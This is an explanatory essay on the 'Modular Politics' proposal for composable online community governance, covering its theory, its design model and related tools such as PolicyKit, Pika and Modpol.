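# Modular Politics: a proposal for composable governance of online communities

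## Why the authors wanted new tools for online self-government

Modular Politics is a proposal for software that online communities could use to govern themselves. The members of a forum, chat server or multiplayer game would build their own system of government from ready-made parts, such as an election or a jury, and could copy parts that other communities had built. Nathan Schneider, Primavera De Filippi, Seth Frey, Joshua Z. Tan and Amy X. Zhang proposed it in *Modular Politics*, which they posted as a preprint in May 2020. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published the final version in April 2021 in its journal for computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people use computers to do things together.

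The five authors came from different fields. Schneider is a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, De Filippi a legal scholar at Harvard and the French research agency CNRS, and Zhang a computer scientist at the University of Washington. When Tan and Frey (2020) presented the proposal in *Metagovernance*, a talk that June, Tan was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford and Frey a behavioural scientist who taught communication at the University of California, Davis. They were connected through the Metagovernance Project, or Metagov, a research group on online self-government. According to Metagov, it grew out of "Governing Virtual Worlds", a 2019 seminar at Harvard Law School where Tan was the teaching assistant and De Filippi a guest lecturer, and it became an independent nonprofit in January 2020. On a grants site, Metagov also describes the work on the paper as part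 of its origin. All five authors later appeared in the Metagov directory as research directors or board members. This overlap matters because some of the best evidence for their premise comes from the authors themselves.

### The permissions model

Nearly all community software runs on roles and permissions. Each member has a role (owner, administrator, moderator, ordinary user), and each role has a list of permitted actions. When somebody tries to delete a post or remove a person, the software checks the list and allows or refuses the action. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) traces this model to the file permissions of UNIX, an operating system then nearly fifty years old. The model works well for deciding who may change a file on a shared computer, but much less well for anything that takes several people and some time. A vote, for example, needs an electorate, a deadline,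 a threshold and a consequence, and a permission check only determines whether one person may do something at one moment.

Communities that want more than this have to do the work by hand. English Wikipedia makes major decisions by open deliberation, but its software, MediaWiki, supports only permissions. Volunteers run the procedure themselves with custom bots, and administrators often carry out the result. Polling tools such as Facebook's collect opinions but do not enforce the outcome. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some platforms have gone further. The news site Slashdot had users review the moderators, and the game League of Legends and the Chinese network Weibo both set up juries. But the platforms' own developers designed those systems, and members who disliked them could only petition the company or leave.

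*Modular Politics* opens with the complaint that most community platforms lack juries, political parties, term limits and formal debates, all ordinary features of government offline. Most also lack elections and boards. The few exceptions do not affect the main point, which is about what a community can set up for itself.

### Implicit feudalism

Schneider calls the result implicit feudalism, an idea he developed in the journal article *Admins, mods, and benevolent dictators for life* (2022) and the book *Governable Spaces* (2024). "Feudalism" is a metaphor for many small communities side by side, each under a power that ordinary members cannot change. It is implicit because no platform advertises it, and many advertise the opposite. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Implicit Feudalism*, he contrasts online groups with his mother's garden club, which has eight pages of bylaws and has relied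 on its rules since the 1960s. He had found nothing as simple and effective in any online group, including a 500-person email list he ran.

His explanation is historical. The bulletin-board systems of the late 1970s typically ran on a computer in somebody's house, and callers reached them by telephone. The owner paid for the machine, feared legal trouble over what people posted, and could shut the board down. The callers' one real protection was that they could start a board of their own. Even a community that tried to share power could run into the same problem. LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world on a machine at the research company Xerox PARC, had moved to a system of petitions and votes, but in 1996 its administrators took back a veto, arguing that whoever was responsible for the hardware would have to answer for its use.

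None of this applies to a Facebook group, which runs on Facebook's computers. Schneider argues that the pattern survived because it became a way to reward moderators. In the early 1990s, America Online gave volunteer moderators cheaper access. Some of them protested that they were doing profitable work for very little, and the US Department of Labor took an interest. Later platforms offered no such discounts, but let moderators run their groups as they chose. Members could complain, and they could leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. But they had little of what Schneider and Frey call effective voice, meaning speech that binds the people in charge.

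Schneider's own cases suggest that the software is less responsible for this than the label implies. Wikipedia uses the same software as the 683 wikis that one study examined on the commercial host Wikia, most of which tended towards oligarchy. Git, the program that most open-source projects use to track changes in their code, treats no developer's copy as the official one, yet Linus Torvalds, who wrote it for Linux, still decides what Linux releases. Schneider replies that informal power takes over where nobody writes down rules, and that communities such as Wikipedia and Debian (a Linux-based operating system whose developers elect their leader) escaped the default only through long and deliberate effort. That seems right, but it means that people can govern themselves democratically with the present tools if they are willing to create and run most of the procedures by hand. Schneider is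 open about preferring democracy, and grants that feudal arrangements may suit a community's early days.

### Evidence from Minecraft servers

Frey had already studied many communities in which the founder starts with all the power. In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2019) examined servers for Minecraft, a building game that people often play on machines run by unpaid amateurs. A new server has one administrator and almost no rules. The administrator adds rules by installing plugins, which are small programs from a public catalogue. For instance, one plugin creates private storage to prevent theft, and another keeps a public history of every object in the world.

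Frey and Sumner queried 370,000 servers several times a day from November 2014 to November 2016. They dropped about 220,000 that were disconnected, 70,000 that did not last a month and 75,000 that did not report their rules in full. They also excluded large, professional for-profit servers. That left 5,216 communities. They measured the size an administrator was aiming for by the maximum number of players the server would admit at once. They measured success by the size of the core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row.

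Most servers failed by this measure. The median lifetime was eight weeks and the median core group was one person. Only 35% of administrators ever gathered a core group larger than themselves, and fewer than 5% gathered one larger than four people. Among larger servers, those with more governance plugins had larger core groups, and so did those whose plugins covered more kinds of problem, from vandalism to overloaded processors. Frey and Sumner read this as support for the view that institutions grow complicated because they need to in their circumstances, but they concede that the data are correlational and that success might instead lead administrators to add rules.

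In *Introducing Modpol, a Game Mod for Governance* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2022), Schneider's lab took the study to show that autocracy is the norm, and asked whether it would remain so if players had other tools. That description is fair, since Frey and Sumner say these communities are not democracies. But the result is nearly built into the game, which gives every founder complete control at the start. The failure rate is not evidence against autocracy, because the study had no comparison group of democratic servers, which might have failed just as often. Schneider nonetheless cites the rate to argue that feudal rule is not uniquely effective.

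Other findings fit the premise less well. Plugins that strengthen the administrator were the most common type, and servers with higher player limits used more of them (p < 0.001, among the 1,837 servers with at least a minimal core group). Frey and Sumner conclude that communities benefit from a strong administrator, and their abstract describes large successful communities as relying more on such rules. They reason that players can leave easily, so if authority concentrates in the larger servers, it is probably because players like it that way. But administrator plugins showed no significant relation to the size of the core group, either alone or in combination with the player limit, so the study does not show that giving administrators more power made servers succeed. A later analysis of Minecraft servers, *Institutional similarity drives cultural similarity among online communities* (2022),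 linked similarity between servers' rules to the players the servers had in common, which suggests that players carry some rules from server to server whether or not the rules work.

Minecraft's plugins may be the most awkward fact for *Modular Politics*. Players had written almost 20,000 of them, according to *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* (2022), which draws on the same two years of queries. Frey and Sumner thought an administrator could combine plugins to build virtually any system of government, yet Minecraft was still full of autocrats. The obvious explanation is that only the administrator could install a plugin. If that is right, members need some say over which parts their community uses, as well as a supply of parts.

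### Ostrom's framework

To describe what communities might build instead, the authors used Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD), a framework that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues developed for studying how groups make and change their own rules. Ostrom received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her research on people who share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems.

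The basic unit of IAD is the action situation, a setting in which participants make decisions under a set of rules. To describe one, an analyst lists who takes part and in what positions, what people in each position may do, what they know, how their choices combine into an outcome, and what they gain or lose from it. Suppose a forum has to decide whether to ban a member. Under the permissions model, one moderator decides, using whatever information is available. Suppose instead that three members drawn by lot read the accused person's reply, and a ban requires two of their votes. The possible outcomes are the same, but the positions, the information and the method of combining choices have changed, so this is a different action situation.

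Action situations can also be nested, because the outcome of one can be a rule in another. In IAD, people go about their daily business at the operational level, set the rules for that business at the collective-choice level, and decide who makes rules and how at the constitutional level. Zhang and colleagues quote Ostrom's finding that successful communities let people affected by the rules take part in changing them. In the permissions model, one person tends to hold power at all three levels.

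Finally, the framework allows for polycentric arrangements, with several partly independent centres of decision that overlap, nest or compete. Schneider's favourite example from software would qualify, because no single group governs all of it. Torvalds rules the core of Linux, Debian's elected government builds an operating system around that core, and a company with a self-appointed dictator turns Debian into the more polished Ubuntu.

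The authors preferred IAD to the usual taxonomies of regimes because it breaks institutions into parts. A taxonomy classifies a whole system as, for example, a democracy or an oligarchy. Wikipedia would be hard to classify as either, because it has elected administrators, open deliberation and a founder who retains special authority. In IAD, it can be described as a set of linked situations with different rules.

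The authors also preferred IAD to game theory, though the difference here is smaller because an action situation resembles a game. Game theorists usually fix the players, moves and payoffs before working out what rational people would do, but a self-governing community can change all of these as it goes along. Experiments also gave reason for caution about game theory. In those that Ostrom reviewed in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, people who shared a resource took less of it and earned more together once they could talk, even though game theory predicted that talking would make no difference.

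*Modular Politics* acknowledges that IAD, its chosen framework, may neglect power, history and identity. This concession is larger than it may look, because implicit feudalism, the paper's diagnosis of the problem, is a historical account of power and so relies on the subjects that IAD handles least well.

### Four design goals

The authors wanted many platforms to share a governance layer, which would consist of software and standards for making and carrying out group decisions. They set four goals for it.

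Modularity means that platform operators and members can create, import and arrange parts into a coherent whole. This is close to a translation of IAD into software. If institutions consist of nested action situations, then each kind of situation can have its own program, called a Module, and Modules can be nested by having one call another.

Expressiveness means that the layer can carry out as wide a range of processes as possible. It addresses the narrow range of the permissions model and reflects Ostrom's view that different circumstances call for different institutions.

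Portability means that a community on one platform can reuse and adapt a tool made for another. At present, copying a platform's software does not copy its governance. Anyone can install MediaWiki, for example, but the new site comes with one all-powerful administrator and none of the procedures that Wikipedians spent years working out.

Interoperability means that governance systems on different platforms can exchange data and affect each other's decisions. Polycentric government needs this, and so do many ordinary groups. For example, an open-source project may debate on an email list and keep its code elsewhere. Schneider observes that whoever controls the list then controls the software. Interoperability could let a vote on the list take effect in the code, which would give the vote more weight.

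Modularity and expressiveness are in tension, because parts by different authors fit together only if they follow a common form, and any common form rules something out. For example, a standard election Module might take a list of candidates and return one winner on a fixed date. Many other Modules could use that result. But a community whose members may withdraw their support from a delegate at any time has no fixed date and perhaps no single winner, so it must either change its practice or write something that other Modules cannot use. A looser standard would allow more kinds of government, but fewer parts would work together without extra programming.

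*Modular Politics* sketches an approach but is not a specification that a programmer could build from. It favours no one form of government. The authors accept that people could use such tools to build oppressive regimes, which is hard to avoid if the tools are meant to express as many processes as possible.

This kind of neutrality is hard to maintain in practice. If defaults steer people, as Schneider argues, then a governance layer will too, because every new community has to start with some rule. When his lab wrote Modpol, an early implementation for a Minecraft-like game, it made the consent of all members the starting rule and let groups choose autocracy instead.

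## How the proposed system would work

*Modular Politics* describes a model with only a few parts and explains them through an invented multiplayer game called Guilded Age. In the game, teams called guilds gather materials and compete to build monuments. Each guild has up to 100 players and its own server, run by an administrator. Guilds cannot change the rules of the game, but they choose their own governments. Before each round, players can compare those governments and decide which guild to join.

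### The parts

The Platform is the host software, in this case the game. It has accounts, objects and events, but no elections or juries. The Instance, the copy of Modular Politics inside the Platform, turns those accounts and objects into two kinds of entity. A User is anything that acts, such as a person or a bot. A Resource is an object or action that Users can affect, such as a tool or a post. Each entity has a state, such as a player's rank or a post's visibility. When a decision changes that state, the Instance makes the matching change on the Platform. Whoever operates the Platform also configures the Instance, and so decides who may use it and what it may govern.

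An Org has Users and Resources as members and applies its own rules to them. A guild would be an Org, and its officers might form a smaller Org inside it. Only guild members could join the officers' Org, and they would still be subject to the guild's rules. A guild could also keep its best tools in an Org that only players of a certain rank may join. Orgs can also exist side by side, but the model doesn't specify what happens when two of them give the same member contradictory orders.

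The rules come from Modules, which correspond to IAD's action situations. A Module takes inputs of stated types, runs a procedure and returns an output. For example, the guild could pass the User returned by an election Module to a second Module that appoints the guild's leader, and it could join the two into a larger Module. A Module can also do several jobs. A petition Module, for instance, lets members start a petition, sign it or check its progress. Anyone who can use a Module can see its source code, which helps members who can read code.

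A Policy is a setting. The election Module would have one Policy for the length of the leader's term and another for the support a candidate needs. Members can change a Policy without writing a new Module. A Module can also change a Policy, so a guild could vote to shorten its leader's term and the software would carry out the decision.

Modules can also work across servers. Two guilds could make a contract by connecting their Instances through an API, an interface that lets programs send each other requests. If one guild broke the contract, a Module would automatically pay restitution to the other. This would work well for a promise to deliver 50 blocks of stone, which software can count, but badly for a promise to help in good faith.

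Modules may also be incompatible even when their types match. In his doctoral thesis, *Institutions under composition*, Tan (2022) describes a later program for online agreements that he built with Luke Miller. They used it to make two systems, one for agreements between Twitter users and one for crowdfunding essays. Both began with a step that produced an agreement, so in principle the two steps were interchangeable. In practice, the Twitter system identified each agreement by its first tweet and looked for everything else in the replies, while the essay system assembled its agreements from a website, direct messages and email. Later steps relied on these details, which the type did not record. Tan concludes that the interfaces need to be stricter, even if this reduces flexibility.

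A Monitor is a Module that can read the state of the system but not change it. It takes in data about Users, Resources, Policies or other Modules, and returns a yes or no, a score or a list of figures. A Monitor can still have harsh effects through other Modules. For example, one Monitor might compare how fast the guilds are building. "Modular Politics" suggests that a guild could connect such a measure to a Module that cancels its players' breaks whenever the guild falls behind.

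### A jury for the sculpture group

In the paper's social media example, a group of several thousand people shares news about sculpture. The social network is the Platform, the group is an Org, its members are Users and their posts are Resources. The founders have installed a Module that lets any member make a proposal, which passes if a majority of active members vote for it.

Some members post pictures of sculptures that others find obscene, and the majority passes several rules against such pictures. The founders, who still have the usual moderating powers, try to enforce the rules, but members complain that they are careless and do not explain their decisions. Somebody proposes a jury Module, and it passes. Now, when a member flags a post, the software hides it and draws five people at random from those who have volunteered for jury duty. A juror who favours removal must say which rule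 the post broke. If no juror objects to removal, the post is removed permanently, but a single objection restores it.

A few members start to think the juries are too strict. They cannot win a majority to abolish the system, but they win one for a bot that publishes how many posts members flagged and how the juries voted. In the model's terms, the bot is a Monitor. Members use its figures to identify the rules jurors find most ambiguous and rewrite them. Juries then remove fewer posts.

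The requirement that all five jurors agree is a Policy, and a lot depends on it. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from *Modular Politics*. Suppose that each juror independently favours removing a certain post with probability 0.8. All five agree with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the post comes back two times out of three. If the group changes the Policy to a simple majority, the probability of removal is

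10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

The usual result is now reversed, even though the jurors and their opinions have not changed. If each juror would remove a post with probability 0.2, the post would be removed about 3 times in 10,000 under unanimity and about 6 times in 100 under a simple majority. Real jurors would not be fully independent, and if they shared the same tastes, they would agree more often than these figures suggest.

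The complaints of censorship in the story are a little surprising, since unanimity is so lenient. One possible reason is that the jurors are volunteers, who may care more about obscenity than other members do. Another is that the software hides a post as soon as one person flags it, so a single hostile member could keep many posts hidden while the juries deliberated. The group could limit this with another Policy, such as one requiring three flags before hiding a post. The jury is feasible to build in software, since Zhang and colleagues had already programmed one in PolicyKit.

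### Who grants the permissions

Permissions are Policies too. Each takes a User and a requested action, and either allows or blocks the action. This is close to the permissions model that "Modular Politics" criticises, but importantly, a permission can depend on the output of a Module. For example, a server could allow only players who have won an election to create Orgs.

Every Org inherits the restrictions of the Org that contains it, and all Orgs inherit those of the Instance. If the Instance forbids calls from outside, no guild on that server can accept one, even if its members vote unanimously for a contract that requires it.

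In Modular Politics, all permissions derive from what the Platform's administrators specify for the Instance, so self-government depends on their consent. They can choose whether to load a Module that lets members add other Modules and change Policies, and nothing in the model stops them from reversing that choice later. Minecraft's players were in much the same position with plugins. Modpol is also hierarchical. Nobody can remove the Org at its base, and removing any other Org also removes the Orgs inside it.

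Whoever owns a server can switch it off, and no software running on that server can prevent this. The model can let players see who holds power in a guild before they join. This helps them choose between rulers but gives them no say over the one they choose. "Modular Politics" predicts that founders with high reputations will attract players to autocratic guilds.

The two longer examples in "Modular Politics" avoid the problem because the people in charge give power away at the start. The sculpture group's founders installed the voting Module. In the other, the founder of an open-source mobile operating system loses patience and sets up an elected legislature, executive and judiciary. She does not run for office, but developers continue to defer to her, and the elected leaders complain that they have no real mandate. They add a Monitor that publishes how much each developer takes part in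 governing the project. Participation rises, developers begin to listen to each other more than to her, and eventually she wins a seat in the legislature. Even in this invented story, a formal constitution does not end the founder's informal authority. The paper does not describe a community whose founder refuses to give up power, which is the case that implicit feudalism gives most reason to worry about.

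### Three routes to working software

"Modular Politics" compares three ways to implement its design in software. In the first, one organisation would run a central service that Platforms would use through an API. This would be convenient and consistent, with one collection of vetted Modules, and fees could pay for development. But communities would have to trust an outside organisation with their governance, and the authors expect some to refuse.

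Another possibility is a distributed ledger, a shared record that many computers maintain together, as in a blockchain. Platforms could take part without handing control to a central authority. However, "Modular Politics" described many ledgers as not ready for wide use. Ledgers also usually depend on tokens with a market value, which could make governance expensive and limit the kinds of institutions people could build.

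"Modular Politics" favors an open standard, a public specification of how any compliant system must behave. Programmers could write different open-source libraries that would still work together, and anyone who wanted a central service or a ledger could build one to the same standard. Platforms could leave out features they did not need. A community would govern the standard, presumably using Modular Politics.

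These are good reasons, but an open standard also postpones some hard decisions. Platforms cannot rely on a feature that other Platforms may omit, so somebody has to decide how much of the standard is compulsory. A standard also has no effect until platforms adopt it, and a company that benefits from controlling its users has little reason to do so. Theoretical work by Tan and Petrov (2021), *A type system of digital institutions*, ran into a related problem. They tried to match the services of different platforms, such as voting and reputation, to standard mathematical models, and their main difficulty was that they had to build the standard before they could build the models.

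### Gaps that the authors admit

*Modular Politics* acknowledges that it has not shown that communities would innovate faster with modular tools. Tan later argued that modular parts make experiments easier and failures less damaging. This argument is plausible but is not evidence, and *Modular Politics* notes that other factors, such as how easy the software is to use, could help or hinder innovation.

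"Modular Politics" also acknowledges that its design must have political biases, but does not examine them. One likely bias is towards explicit rules. A group that decides by custom, or by a chairman's judgment of what the meeting wants, would have to turn its practice into a program before it could use a Module for it. In his conclusion, Tan wonders whether institutions might improve faster without explicit rules that people can read, much as a social network's algorithm governs what its users see. This would spare communities the work of drafting rules, but members cannot easily challenge a rule they cannot read, which seems a serious drawback for a project about self-government.

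Modular Politics leaves security to a later stage of design. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one person's fake accounts make up 20% of the large pool of volunteers from which the sculpture group draws its five jurors. At least one juror will then be a fake with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Under the unanimity rule, that person could block about two-thirds of all removals. Under a simple majority, the fakes would control the jury only about 6% of the time. The best Policy therefore depends partly on how well the Instance checks identities, but the model does not specify how it should check them.

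The transparency provided by monitors and readable code helps members hold their leaders to account, but it could also expose a group of activists to a hostile government. *Private Hierarchical Governance for Encrypted Messaging* (2024) proposes instead that members' devices carry out the community's governance and keep it private. A separate moderation service would handle problems that the community needs to take to the platform.

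"Modular Politics" does not define which governments its model could express, so nobody can test whether the model is as expressive as its authors hope. Tan explains that a proof would require defining a broad class of governance structures, defining what counts as a modular model of them, and showing that a fixed set of operations can generate every member of the class. He leaves this to future work.

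### Joining institutions mathematically

The nearest thing to a formal theory comes from a separate project by Frey, Tan and two specialists. *Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2023) explains how to build models of large institutions out of small games. Tan calls the two projects conceptual twins, although the published version of the games paper does not cite *Modular Politics*.

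Its basic unit is the open game, which has connections for other games, unlike an ordinary game, which is complete in itself, with its own players, choices and payoffs. Tan labels four of these connections. X is the information arriving from other games, Y is the player's action, R is the payoff the player receives for it, and S is the payoff passed back to earlier games. Information and actions run forwards in time, while payoffs run backwards, because people choose with later consequences in mind. Mathematically, an open game is an arrow between two boundaries in a symmetric monoidal category, a structure in which arrows can join end to end or side by side. When the boundaries match, joining open games always produces another open game.

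Frey and colleagues describe four operations. Sequential composition puts one game after another, and parallel composition has people play games at the same time. Substitution replaces one part with another that has the same inputs and outputs. For example, a committee could replace a single decision-maker. Branching lets the outcome of one game determine which game comes next. Branching is the most relevant to self-government because it can represent a vote whose result is a new set of rules.

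One of Frey and colleagues' examples comes from studies of irrigation in Nepal by Ostrom and others. Farmers near the head of a channel can take so much water that those near the tail have too little. The code that accompanies their 2021 preprint starts with three farmers and 10 units of water. Each farmer can open a gate slightly and take 2 units, or flood the field and take up to 5. If all three open their gates slightly, any one of them would gain by flooding instead, so this is not a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone). It is an equilibrium for all three to flood, in which case the first two take all the water and the third gets none.

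Next they add a monitor, who receives 20% of each farmer's water and can take another 70% from anyone who floods. A farmer now keeps 1.6 units by showing restraint and 0.5 by flooding, so an equilibrium exists in which the monitor works and everyone shows restraint.

In one variant, four farmers share 9 units of water, and one of them acts as the monitor, at no cost and for no pay. If the monitor is the farmer at the head of the channel, there is an equilibrium in which the monitor shirks and the first two farmers flood their fields. If the monitor is the farmer at the tail, the same choices are not an equilibrium, because that farmer gets nothing by shirking and 2 units by working. A Module that works in one community may therefore fail in another just because a different sort of person fills the role.

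Frey and colleagues modelled only one season and found that no single mechanism made equal sharing stable, so they had to combine several incentives. Their method, open games, made the variants easier to build. In the usual notation, a game between three farmers with two choices each needs a table of 8 outcomes and 24 payoffs. Adding a monitor doubles the outcomes to 16, and anyone who then changes the cost of monitoring has to edit 8 of them. With open games, the modeller adds two boxes to a diagram and connects them.

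This is a better way to describe institutions, but it does not make them easier to predict. The authors say that classical game theory could in principle represent the same games, and that their method does not find new equilibria or speed up the search for known ones. A large institution may have hundreds of equilibria, and the method does not predict which one people will reach. Tan adds that the software can handle only a minority of the standard definitions of a solution. Some of this work continues. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) extends open games to approximate solutions, and *Game Petri Nets* (2026) treats open games as a complement to its own way of linking games.

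Nobody has yet shown that the Modules of Modular Politics are open games. To model the sculpture group's jury, for example, a researcher would have to decide how much each juror gains or loses when a picture disappears, when it returns, and when the juror does not vote. A researcher can reasonably assume that farmers want water, but it is much less clear what volunteer jurors want, and the model's prediction depends on it.

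## Software that put the ideas into practice

Schneider's lab built Modpol, the only program intended to implement Modular Politics. PolicyKit, a separate project, lets members of a Slack workspace or a Reddit forum write rules that software then enforces. Zhang, Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein developed it alongside *Modular Politics* and presented it in October 2020, five months after the preprint. Both papers draw on Ostrom's framework and list Zhang as an author, and Zhang and colleagues thanked Frey and the Metagov group for feedback. But PolicyKit has no Orgs or Modules, so its record is evidence about the general idea of a governance layer more than about the Modular Politics model.

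### Rules as short programs

PolicyKit separates actions from policies. An action is a single event, such as a member posting a message. A policy is a short Python program that decides whether actions of a certain kind may happen. It is much bigger than a Policy in Modular Politics, which is only a setting. Changing the size of a jury in PolicyKit, for example, requires editing the code.

Actions and policies are each divided into two layers. The platform layer covers everyday activity, such as posting messages and renaming channels. The constitution layer covers changes to the government, such as appointing a moderator or adding a policy, and a community might require a two-thirds vote for these. Zhang and colleagues adapted the division from IAD, merging its operational and collective-choice levels into one. A new community starts with a single constitution policy, which lets any member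 propose a change to the rules and requires a majority to approve it.

The main example is a PolicyKit policy for renaming channels, the separate chat rooms in a Slack workspace. When a member renames a channel, Slack notifies PolicyKit, which runs a function called `filter` to test whether the policy covers this kind of action. It does, so `initialize` picks three members at random as a jury and stores their names. Next, `check` counts the yes votes. There are none yet, so PolicyKit restores the old name, and `notify` messages the jurors to tell them to deliberate before voting. They vote by adding an emoji to the message, and `check` runs again at intervals. Once it finds two yes votes, `pass` renames the channel. If two days go by without them, the proposal fails, and `fail` does nothing because the old name is already back.

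The program takes up less than a page, but small choices in it matter. The member who proposed the name can be on the jury, and in a workspace of 30 people this would happen one time in ten. Also, a juror who doesn't vote counts as a no. Suppose everyone likes the new name but each juror has an even chance of opening Slack within two days. The probability of at least two yes votes is then 3(0.5)³ + (0.5)³ = 0.5, so half of these proposals would fail. This would be less of a problem for the sculpture group's jury, because its jurors had volunteered.

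A community can look for such problems before they do harm. If the author leaves pass and fail empty, the policy has no effect, but a log open to all members records what it would have decided. Members can also undo a mistaken decision later, since PolicyKit governs only actions that it can reverse.

Zhang and colleagues programmed several other institutions to show the system's range. One, modelled on Wikipedia's procedure for promoting administrators, requires more than 500 edits and 30 days of membership, and leaves the decision to a senior member after a week of discussion. Another is a two-round caucus that reuses code from an ordinary election. Rules that no program could enforce, such as "Assume good intentions", go into a document that the community can also govern. Combining policies was harder, because when two covered the same action and conflicted, the policy writer had to work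 out by hand which took precedence. *Modular Politics* also leaves this question open for Orgs.

### What the host can refuse

PolicyKit runs on its own server and reaches each platform through the platform's API, so it can govern only what the platform's owner lets outside programs see and reverse. Zhang and colleagues built connections to Slack, Reddit and Discord. Reddit does not reveal how each person votes on a post, so its members had to vote by replying "+1" or "-1". The team examined four other platforms and found that Twitch, GitHub and Discourse had everything PolicyKit needed. The Facebook Groups API gave outside programs no way to reverse an action, for example by deleting a message, so PolicyKit could not govern groups there.

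A community's own administrators have a more direct veto. One of them has to give PolicyKit access before it can do anything, and administrators can later remove it by withdrawing that access. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a weakness of any governance software that runs outside the platform, but they point out that administrators can ignore the rules or delete the community whether or not it uses PolicyKit. Withdrawing access would at least be obvious, because votes would stop taking effect. Still, members keep their new rights only as long as administrators respect them, as LambdaMOO's players found.

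The 2020 paper includes no field study. It shows that programmers can build a jury, but not that members will serve on one or accept its verdicts. In a later interview, Kramer's *Democratizing power in online communities*, Zhang said PolicyKit was still in private testing. A few communities were using it to vote in Slack on payments from Open Collective, a site where groups manage shared money, but the connections to Reddit and Discord still needed a lot of work. With the early version, members had told the researchers what rules they wanted, and the researchers had written the Python. By the time of the interview, Zhang's team was finishing a version that needed no programming.

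### Replacing code with forms

Few communities have a research team to write their rules. Zhang and colleagues had expected programming to deter some members and give more power to those who could code.

*Pika* (Wang, Vincent and colleagues, again including Zhang, 2023) lets users fill in a web form instead of writing code. A user first picks an action, such as renaming a Slack channel, and narrows it with filters, for example to ordinary members renaming #general. The user then picks a procedure from a library that ranges from a benevolent dictator to liquid democracy, in which members can pass their votes to delegates. Each procedure has settings, such as the number of jurors, which work much like Policies in Modular Politics. Optional parts can remind people to vote or announce the result, and they can use information from other parts, for example to thank the jurors by name. Pika turns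 the finished form into Python, and PolicyKit runs it.

Wang and colleagues first tested Pika on 10 people who had experience with community governance but were not programmers. After an introduction of about 18 minutes, each tried to write a policy requiring a consensus vote whenever somebody invited a newcomer to a private channel. Nine succeeded, in 7.5 minutes on average, though the task closely resembled the example in the introduction. The second, harder task was to write a policy that let a member start a ranked vote for administrators by posting a command followed by a list of names. One participant had to leave early, and seven of the other nine succeeded, in 8.6 minutes on average. The two who failed had trouble with the idea of a command that triggers a policy.

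The participants liked Pika but did not find it especially easy to use. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 3.9 that they would like to use it frequently, but only 2.8 that it was easy to use. Four of the 10 spent half their time wording messages to members. These messages are the part of a procedure that most members see, though programmers might easily treat them as an afterthought.

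The second study compared Pika with PolicyKit. Wang and colleagues recruited seven programmers but report that six completed the Pika tasks. With Pika, the programmers took an average of 3.6 minutes on the first task and 4.4 on the second. Each then wrote one of the two policies, chosen at random, in PolicyKit, which took an average of 19.9 minutes for the first policy and 21.6 for the second. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Pika received 75.85 and PolicyKit 35.45.

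Programmers were about five times as fast with forms as with code. The paper's headline figure of 2.5 compares non-programmers using Pika with programmers writing code, and it leaves out the non-programmers who failed. The differences are large, but the exact ratios are unreliable because so few people took part and only about half the programmers attempted each task in PolicyKit.

Everyone also used Pika first. Wang and colleagues chose this order to help PolicyKit, since the programmers would already know the main concepts before writing code. They also let the programmers copy from an example and skip debugging. The study therefore probably understates Pika's speed advantage, unless fatigue slowed people towards the end of sessions that averaged 95 minutes. The usability scores are less reliable, because writing code may seem more annoying than usual right after doing the same job with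 a form.

The non-programmers also proposed more than 25 policies. Pika's library already covered many of them, and others needed new parts or connections to platforms other than Slack, the only one Pika supported. A few did not fit because they depended on a continuing condition. For example, participants wanted an election whenever a channel's administrator had been inactive for a month, but PolicyKit responds to events, and inactivity does not produce any. A rule that removes anyone with more than 10 warnings is easier to rephrase as a response to events, because each warning is an event. The gap is awkward for a project about self-government because an absent administrator keeps every power the software grants.

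Forms reduce the need for programming skill, but somebody still has to program each new part, which in this version meant editing Pika's library directly. Whoever maintains the library also decides which kinds of government are easy to choose. The studies took place in a laboratory setting, where participants did not have to live under the rules they wrote. Wang and colleagues mention that only a few communities were actively using PolicyKit, though the team had been working with communities for several years.

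### Government in a block-building game

Modpol follows the paper much more closely. It runs in Minetest, a free game engine in the style of Minecraft that was renamed Luanti in October 2024. Every player belongs to a base org called Root, and players can form further orgs inside it. Modules handle tasks such as admitting a member, and most were about a page of Lua code when the University of Colorado Boulder introduced Modpol. One module can call another, so an org could admit people by asking for everyone's consent, tossing a coin or referring the question to a different org. Modpol gives powers to groups, not individuals, so players who want a king have to create an org with one member and defer to it.

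By the time Schneider wrote *Governable Spaces*, the software's starting rule had changed from the consent of all members to trust, which lets any member take any available action until the org decides otherwise. Requiring everyone's consent allows one obstinate member to block everything. The trust rule removes that veto, but one reckless member can do a great deal of damage before anybody else has a say. Schneider writes that turning the framework into code forced the team to face assumptions it had not had to spell out on paper.

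Whoever runs the server still has power over the orgs. According to *Modpol for Minetest*, MEDLab's guide to the software, administrators can remove a module for every player at once and can reset all the orgs with a command meant for testing.

The lab kept most of the code separate from the Minetest-specific part so that other platforms using Lua could adopt it. One version, MEDLab's *Modpol*, includes a bot for Mastodon, an open social network, but the bot's setup instructions are incomplete.

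There is little sign that players have adopted Modpol. The official download page, Luanti's *Modpol*, lists the latest release as 27 August 2022, still marks the software "Work in Progress", and has no reviews. A funding appeal on the crowdfunding site Gitcoin called Modpol a prototype and proposed a $17,500 project to redesign its interface entirely and study how people used it. The page records $63.43 in contributions. Some servers may nevertheless run Modpol, but the lab's question about whether autocracy would remain the norm has not yet been answered.

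### Connecting platforms

Metagov built its Gateway so that a decision on one service could take effect on another. PolicyKit supplies the rules, and the Gateway lets programs use the same commands on different services. Metagov lists nine supported services, including Slack, Discord, GitHub, Open Collective and Loomio, a site for group decisions.

The clearest example of the Gateway's use is Social.coop, a cooperative that runs a Mastodon server for its members. The members make decisions on Loomio and keep their money on Open Collective. Schneider reports in *Governable Spaces* that the Gateway links the two, so a payment goes through automatically once a proposal has enough approvals. This is interoperability in the paper's sense, and it means the group doesn't have to depend on an administrator to carry out the vote. The success is modest, and Schneider helped to found the community.

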